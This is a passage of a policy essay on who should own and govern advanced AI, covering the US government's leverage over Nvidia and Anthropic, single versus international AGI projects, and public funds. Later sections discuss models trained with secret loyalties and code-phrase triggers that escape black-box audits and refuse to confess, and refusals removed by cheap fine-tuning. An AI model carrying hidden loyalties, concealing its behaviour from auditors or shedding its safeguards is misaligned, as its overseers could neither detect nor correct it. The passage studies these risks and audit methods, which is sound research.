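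Most of the criticism concerned chips that had reached China. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could hold the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said in his written testimony that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply, and that the board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Regulation and public embarrassment had changed how Nvidia's board works, again without the government owning any shares.

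### A stake in Nvidia

On the day Huang returned, Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". On 1 December Semafor reported that senior White House officials thought people should take these comments seriously. But the administration hadn't raised the idea with Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, and no details of the size or structure of a stake had emerged.

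The government has no obvious way to get shares in Nvidia. It turned grants into its stake in Intel, but according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026), it hasn't given Nvidia equivalent funding. Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion when Huang returned, so buying even 1 percent would have cost about $40 billion, more than four times what the government paid for almost a tenth of Intel.

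Nvidia might instead give the government shares in return for a favour, such as export licences. Under a rule from January 2026, Nvidia needs case-by-case approval to sell certain AI chips to China, and the government already takes a share of the proceeds, which Mint estimates at 15 to 20 percent. If Nvidia applied to sell $10 billion of these chips, approval would bring the Treasury $1.5 billion to $2 billion. The government therefore has a financial reason to be lenient even though it owns no part of Nvidia.

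Documents from the lawsuit over the Intel deal suggest how the government could get shares from a reluctant company. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that, according to materials prepared for Intel's board, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The materials also say that "rejection will have consequences" and that the administration could help Intel, including with customers. These are Intel's own materials, and the full notes of the meeting remain under seal at its request. If they are accurate, the government used power it already had over Intel to obtain the shares, whereas people who worry about state ownership usually expect the government to gain power after it gets shares.

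Primack thinks Trump has a different kind of leverage over Nvidia, because Huang owes him his job. He adds that any new directors would probably be more loyal to Huang and therefore to Trump. This is speculation, but if he is right, Trump could influence Nvidia's board without owning voting shares.

### Would the public benefit?

Supporters of government stakes say the public should share in the profits of companies it has helped. By April 2026, the government's Intel investment was worth $36 billion, a gain of $27 billion on paper. A 5 percent stake in an AI company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or roughly $150 for each American, and a 50 percent stake would be worth ten times as much.

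The federal government already taxes these companies' profits at 21 percent, so a 5 percent stake would give it a smaller share than it already collects. Shares have an advantage when a company is growing fast but has little taxable profit, because they can rise in value years before any tax is due. But corporate tax applies to every company, so it gives the Treasury no reason to favor one AI company over its competitors.

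Another argument for public ownership is that it would give voters a say in decisions that founders now make. A small stake would give the public money but almost no say, so this would require a much larger stake or shares with special voting rights. Under the present arrangements, the administration would vote the shares, and a president could use those votes in ways that most voters opposed. Congress could require independent trustees to vote the shares instead.

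Critics doubt that the government can own part of an industry and still treat its companies fairly. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that owning shares turns the government into a referee with a "personal stake in the teams". Some Democrats worry that officials will be more lenient with permit applications from companies the government partly owns. DeHaven also complained that the administration had built its portfolio ad hoc, without legislation. During the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, Congress authorised the programme that bought stakes in banks.

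Nvidia's recent history supports the warning about favouritism, but also shows that government shareholding isn't its only cause. Financial disclosures show that Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. If he still held $30 million of them when Huang returned, he gained about $10 million that morning. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies a conflict of interest. Huang told the Senate that he didn't know Trump had a stake. Barring the government from buying Nvidia shares wouldn't affect the president's own holding or the Treasury's cut of chip sales to China.

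### Where the power came from

| Episode | Source of the government's power | Government shares | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Anthropic in defence work | Procurement law and contracts | None | In force under one law, set aside under another |
| September accord | The White House's influence | None | Signed, but voluntary |
| Huang's return to Nvidia | Investigations, export rules and pressure from the president | None | The board reinstated him |
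| OpenAI's 5 percent | Would come from a gift of shares | None so far | Altman reportedly discussed it |
| Sanders's 50 percent | Would come from an act of Congress | None so far | Congress hasn't passed it |
| Stake in Nvidia | No clear legal route | None so far | Trump has suggested it |

So far, none of these episodes shows ownership replacing regulation at an AI company. The clearest American example is US Steel, where the government used its golden share to keep a plant running. With AI companies, the government has relied on its power to buy their products, issue licenses, investigate and make threats, and it would keep that power even if Congress banned it from owning shares in any company.

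Courts could examine the ban on Anthropic because Hegseth issued a formal decision and the company fought it. Huang's reinstatement is much harder to challenge because officials gave no order, the directors did what the president wanted, and the shareholders who might have sued had just seen the share price jump. The public knows about it mainly because Trump boasted about it and Nvidia had to explain it to investors.

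A controlling stake would have made the same intervention easier to carry out and repeat. Trump and Vance had to persuade Nvidia's directors over a weekend, and the directors could have refused, as Anthropic did. A president who controlled most of the shareholder votes could have replaced directors who refused.

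## Ownership arrangements that could limit concentrated power

A ban on government shareholdings would still let the White House pressure AI companies in other ways, and would leave Elon Musk with most of the votes at SpaceX. Proposals about who should own advanced AI often address only one of these dangers. Four questions help to compare these proposals: who can give orders, who can refuse them, who can see what is going on, and who can remove the person in charge.

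### A government project

In part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), "The Project", former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 there would be a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can. He thought the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture that worked like a defence contractor. They had not done so by early December 2026, but his deadline had not yet passed.

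Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the least bad option. He compared private control of such AI to Musk commanding the nuclear arsenal. He argued that democracies have long kept their armies under control, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He doubted that any company could protect its model weights from Chinese spies without the government's help. He also thought regulators would be too slow to decide matters such as whether an ambiguous safety test should delay a training run by three months.

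Aschenbrenner's argument against private control also counts against the government project he proposes. In a footnote, he says a chief executive wouldn't need employees' help to overthrow the government, because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president who commanded the same AI wouldn't need their help either. Aschenbrenner trusts generals to refuse illegal orders, but AI could take over their work. His security measures would also make it harder for researchers to resist, because they would be constantly monitored and less free to leave. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to move to Microsoft, but the staff of the only American project would have no rival to join.

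He does suggest some safeguards. Congress would have to approve the money, and the Senate might confirm the project's senior officials. Allies could join under an agreement like the one Churchill and Roosevelt made on nuclear weapons, under which neither country could use them against anyone else without the other's consent. But he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

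### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered how a single project would affect racing, security and power.

A single project would end the race between American companies, though regulation might also slow it, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling all its chips would add another six months to its lead. It could then pause for most of a year to work on safety and still finish first. But if China responded by merging its own projects and gained eight months, the American lead would shrink to four months.

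A single project would also give spies fewer targets, but each spy would try harder because there would be more to steal. The project might not employ fewer people than several companies would. An example in the discussion under an online copy of the analysis *Should there be just one western AGI project* compares three companies of 100 people each with a government project that hires 1,000 to beat China. Spies would then have over three times as many people to try to bribe.

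Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single AI project would concentrate power. If the project hid something, no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose it. It wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have much weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. A government could order the project to sell access and publish its risk assessments, but it could later withdraw the order, whereas companies that compete for customers have to keep selling even if the government doesn't want them to.

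Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance, because of the risk of concentrated power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. Their conclusion depends partly on how dangerous they think misaligned AI is. They put the chance of disaster from it below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower and more careful project.

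One reader objected that each project carries a separate risk. If every project has a 5 percent chance of producing an AI that escapes control, the chance that at least one does is 5 percent with one project and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, with three. The reader thought a single failure could be catastrophic because destroying is easier than defending. The risk of theft adds up in the same way. If spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from one central project and a 33 percent chance of stealing them from each of three smaller ones, they have about a 70 percent chance of getting at least one set from the three.

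The reply was that one success might also rescue everyone. If each project has a 40 percent chance of learning how to make AI reliably safe, five projects have a 92 percent chance that at least one of them will. That helps only if the successful project shares its method or uses it to protect others, and the reader doubted that companies would give away such a valuable secret. All these figures also assume that projects succeed or fail independently. Companies that copy one another's training methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so having three projects instead of one may change the odds less than calculated.

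In a later exchange, one of the authors still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. That view seems sensible given how little evidence there is. Nobody has built AGI under either arrangement, and the Manhattan Project is a poor guide because the government had no domestic rivals already building atomic bombs.

### A project that only trains models

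Hadshar and Davidson also mention a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access to the public. No company could then start a race by training a bigger model, and the project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or decide what a chatbot told them about a political scandal.

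The design moves power away from the project's head, but perhaps not the most dangerous power. The project would see each new model first and could keep using its best one for research. Its staff could also build a secret loyalty into a model before passing it to the companies, whose products might all inherit that loyalty. The companies would therefore need enough access to inspect the models they received, and some way to learn about models the project kept. No country has tried this with AI, and the proposal doesn't settle who would appoint the project's head.

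### A project with several governments

Sharing an AI project among governments would make it harder for one president to misuse. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties. He ranked a national project best for security but worst for the risk of misuse, which includes eroding democracy at home. An allied project ranked best on five properties but worst on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and he says researchers don't agree on them.

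Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a much more detailed design, modelled on Intelsat, a consortium that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Outside the project, members would need permission for any training run above a set size, and would have to let inspectors check that the resulting AI couldn't automate AI research.

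The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the eight other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. All nine founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

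The draft treaty has some gaps. Companies that buy shares get no votes, so if they bought the entire 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or about 67.5 percent. It could then reach two-thirds alone, unless the treaty fixed its voting share separately. The only protection left would be the requirement that the founders agree, which is in the summary but not in the text of the treaty. The list of major decisions also doesn't include dismissing the project's head, so the United States could apparently do that by itself.

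Forethought adds two physical checks. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could disable the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, perhaps using a method called secret sharing. In a simple version, the key for decrypting the weights is the point where a line crosses an axis on a graph, and each of nine countries receives a different point on the line. Any two countries can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one point alone gives no information about the key. A more complicated curve can raise the number of countries needed from two to six.

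Dividing the weights protects a stored copy better than one in use. A data centre has to assemble the model to run it, so whoever controls the data centre may still be able to copy or misuse the model. The design also lets other governments stop the project but not direct it.

| | Several private companies | US government project | Training-only project | International project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
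| Who can give orders | Each company's board or founder | The president | The project's head for training, each company for its own product | The United States alone on ordinary matters |
| Who can refuse | Staff, who can join a rival | Congress, by withholding money, and staff if they can still leave | Companies, if they can do without the project's models | Other founders, on major decisions |
| Who can see | Staff, and outsiders the company lets in | Officials with security clearance and some members of Congress | Companies, but only for models they receive | Founding governments |
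| Who can remove the head | The board or a controlling founder | The president | Undecided | Apparently the United States |

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if several governments are included and one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It also points out that nobody has designed or tested company boards for governing political power. But several governments can also share an interest in surveillance, and the other eight founders might hesitate to switch off data centres that their own economies relied on. Intelsat shows that countries can run an expensive technology together with unequal votes, but not that they could restrain a member who wanted to use the technology to seize power. The person who proposed the international design has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

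### Shares without votes

A government could instead leave AI companies in private hands and own non-voting shares in them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes holding the shares in a public fund, separate from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The fund would have no special power over models' outputs. Its stake wouldn't exempt a company from competition law or liability, or entitle it to a bailout.

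This would stop the president from using the shares to give orders, but founders could still give orders because they would keep their votes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered an AGI company owned by people and public funds all over the world, but he allows for several classes of shares with different voting rights. Founders who held the shares with more votes might still control such a company, as Musk controls SpaceX with 85 percent of the votes.

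Norway's oil fund owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies and votes its shares. Its managers, who work for the central bank, may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any of these companies. They publish their voting guidelines and announce each vote five days before a company's annual meeting, so a minister would find it hard to use the votes secretly to get a favour from a company. But the fund seldom outvotes a powerful founder. In November 2025 the fund, which owned about 1 percent of Tesla, opposed a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, which passed with more than three-quarters of the votes cast.

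Alaska has put part of its oil income into a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, which cut the payment from over $2,000 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the dividend, like other spending, needs the legislature's approval. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising to restore full payments. People may therefore defend a dividend at elections, but Alaska's gave residents no say in what any company did.

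Norway's and Alaska's funds are not close models for an American stake in American AI companies. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so Norway doesn't regulate most of what the fund owns. Alaska's fund invested oil income in many kinds of shares and property, so regulating one oil company hardly affects the dividend it pays. A fund that held only AI shares would have a much stronger reason to oppose rules for AI.

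Suppose a new safety rule would cut an AI company's value by $1 billion but save other companies $1.5 billion by preventing fraud. A public fund that owned 5 percent of the AI company and nothing else would lose $50 million, while one that owned 5 percent of all the companies would gain $25 million. Selling most of the AI shares and buying a broad mix would therefore reduce the conflict of interest, but some conflict would remain because a rule that protects people's privacy may not make any company richer.

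*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, by Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, argues that public ownership makes corporate influence over the government more likely. They expect the managers of a fund that owned part of Nvidia to support chip sales as keenly as the company's private investors do. As an example, they say that Norway's fund hasn't steered oil companies towards greener policies, and that the government's dependence on these companies has held back climate action. This mixes up the fund, which invests abroad, with the ministry that holds Norway's two-thirds stake in its main oil company, Equinor.

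A better example is the Norwegian parliament's decision in November 2025 to suspend new ethical exclusions of companies from the country's sovereign wealth fund while it reviewed the rules. The government feared that the existing rules would force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. Norway changed its ethical rules for investing rather than its laws on AI, but the size of the investment was part of the reason, and would have been even if the fund had no votes.

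### Separating the owner from the regulator

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has long recommended that governments separate the body that owns companies from those that regulate them. An official who supervises AI safety would then have no responsibility for the value of the state's shares in AI companies. In its guidelines for state-owned companies, last revised in 2024, the OECD also recommends that governments publish their goals for each company and leave daily management to its board.

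The United States doesn't separate ownership from regulation in Intel's case, since the Commerce Department holds the shares and also licenses exports of advanced chips. Moving the shares to another body would be an improvement because it would make it harder for an official to offer an export licence while asking for a favour.

But a president who can dismiss the heads of both bodies can still tell them to cooperate. A study of European utilities by Bortolotti and colleagues found indirect evidence that politicians put such pressure on independent regulators. The OECD's guidelines aren't legally binding, and a government determined to misuse a company has little reason to follow them. Giving the fund's trustees fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct, would limit a president's power to remove the people in charge more than creating a new department would. In the United States, though,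 courts have been giving presidents more freedom to dismiss such officials.

### Public AI beside private companies

Schneier and his co-author would rather governments tax AI companies than own them. They also want governments to build public AI models that compete with private ones. Private companies would then have to offer models at least as good as the public ones or risk losing customers.

Their example is Apertus, an AI model that Swiss universities released in 2025. The universities trained it on a public supercomputer and published its weights, training data and methods. Schneier says it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but he considers it much more transparent and much better at following European rules.

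In the port scandal, a public model would give people somewhere else to ask. It would help most if they already suspected that their usual chatbot's answers left something out. Newspapers could also ask both models the same questions and report any differences. Publishing the weights would protect people from the government as well, because a minister can change the official version but can't recall the copies that universities and newspapers have already downloaded. But those copies would gradually go out of date, and they couldn't answer questions about a scandal that happened after their training unless they could search the news.

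A public model would be more dangerous if people relied on it instead of private ones. Djankov and colleagues found that state ownership of newspapers is associated with weaker political rights, although it's hard to tell which causes which. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* also objects that public ownership of AI may bring only "strong bureaucratic oversight". A small group of experts who make technical decisions out of public view may be no easier for voters to remove than a company's directors.

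In August 2026 Schneier and Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They proposed turning the companies into national laboratories if they failed financially, and running their data centres like local water or power utilities. This split would help limit power, because the people who designed a model wouldn't control all the computers it ran on. But the condition hasn't been met, because Anthropic's shares rose when they began trading that autumn. Several countries, including Spain, Singapore and Switzerland, run public AI laboratories, but there isn't yet good evidence that any of these laboratories has changed how a leading private company behaves.

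### Published rules and several suppliers

Some measures limit owners' power without changing who owns the property. Chile's secret ballot reduced landlords' political power while leaving them their land. Similarly, rules about how a government may use AI could limit a president who had full control of an AI company.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to publish a yearly list of their uses of AI and to apply minimum safeguards to those that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Courts, journalists and Congress can use these lists to know where to look. But the order exempts national security systems, where many of the most dangerous uses would be, and a later administration can replace it. Agencies also don't always follow such rules fully. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete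 or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 lists it examined. A law that covered military and intelligence uses, and required agencies to give the secret details to a committee of Congress, would be harder to evade.

Buying AI from several companies would also limit what any one company could do. Suppose an army buys from three suppliers, and each has an independent, even chance of building systems that would obey an illegal order. If a coup needed all three suppliers' systems, there would be a 12.5 percent chance that all of them would obey. If it needed only one, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that at least one would. Having several suppliers is therefore a good protection against a single company that wants to take over the army, but it also gives a president more chances to find a company that will do what he wants. Competition protects the public from the government only if all the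 suppliers refuse the same things. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could buy other companies' models.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

Voting rules will not reveal whether an owner has secretly trained a model to serve her, so someone has to examine the model. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train secret loyalties into models with published weights in ways that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor can only ask the model questions and read its answers.

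Questioning a model may not be enough to find a hidden loyalty. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, some hidden loyalties appear only after a specific trigger, such as a code phrase, while others depend on the model's own judgement of the situation. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, an auditor who tries a million random prompts has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. An auditor who can study the training data may find the examples that taught the model to respond to the trigger. Likewise, in the experiment at Anthropic, only the teams with access to the weights and data found the hidden objective.

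Researchers are starting to test such methods more systematically. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries. They trained the models not to confess when asked. Researchers can use these models to measure how often an audit finds hidden behaviours. But in these tests they know that every model is hiding something, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A company that plants a loyalty can also practise against the published tests until its model passes.

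The law would have to give auditors access that owners can't withdraw. An auditor whom the chief executive hires and can dismiss is in a weak position to accuse him, and the outside auditors that six companies promised in the September 2026 accord have no legal powers. One audit before a sale isn't enough, because a company or government can retrain the model afterwards. To check for this, an auditor can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights and later compare it with the fingerprint of the copy in use. Even a tiny change to the weights gives a different fingerprint. The technique is well understood, but it doesn't show why the weights changed or detect changes to the system prompt.

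### AI that refuses its owner

The most direct limit is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has usually needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether an attempt is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it uses fair methods such as elections, whether courts and the press can still hold those involved to account, and whether they are acting openly.

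If the rule worked, five people's help would no longer be enough for the minister to search private conversations. That is much better than depending on the owner's good intentions. But Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to avoid reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, so a refusal may stop the search without anyone outside learning that the minister asked for it.

The larger problem is that the company writes the rule. It can revise the constitution, which it says doesn't fully cover some models it trains for specialised purposes. Anyone who can retrain a model may also be able to remove its refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues made one of OpenAI's models comply with many harmful requests by training it further on 10 examples, for less than 20 cents. Companies have improved their defences since then, but a controlling owner could order the staff to turn them off.

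There is also little direct evidence of how well such rules work. Researchers can ask a model to help plan an obvious coup and count how often it refuses. It is much harder to test whether the model would detect a coup made up of a thousand ordinary tasks, such as drafting a dismissal letter or calculating a political opponent's tax bill. Many copies of the model might each do one task without having access to the whole plan. A model that treated all these tasks as suspicious would be useless to an honest government.

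The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms because it thought a private firm shouldn't decide what the state may do, and companies that train models to refuse certain requests also face this objection. A legislature could answer it by passing a law that requires every supplier of military AI to follow a narrow refusal rule, such as a ban on helping anyone suspend an election. The rule would have democratic authority, the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by changing suppliers, and an owner couldn't lawfully remove it. Without such a law, a supplier takes a risk by building refusals into its models, as the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic showed.
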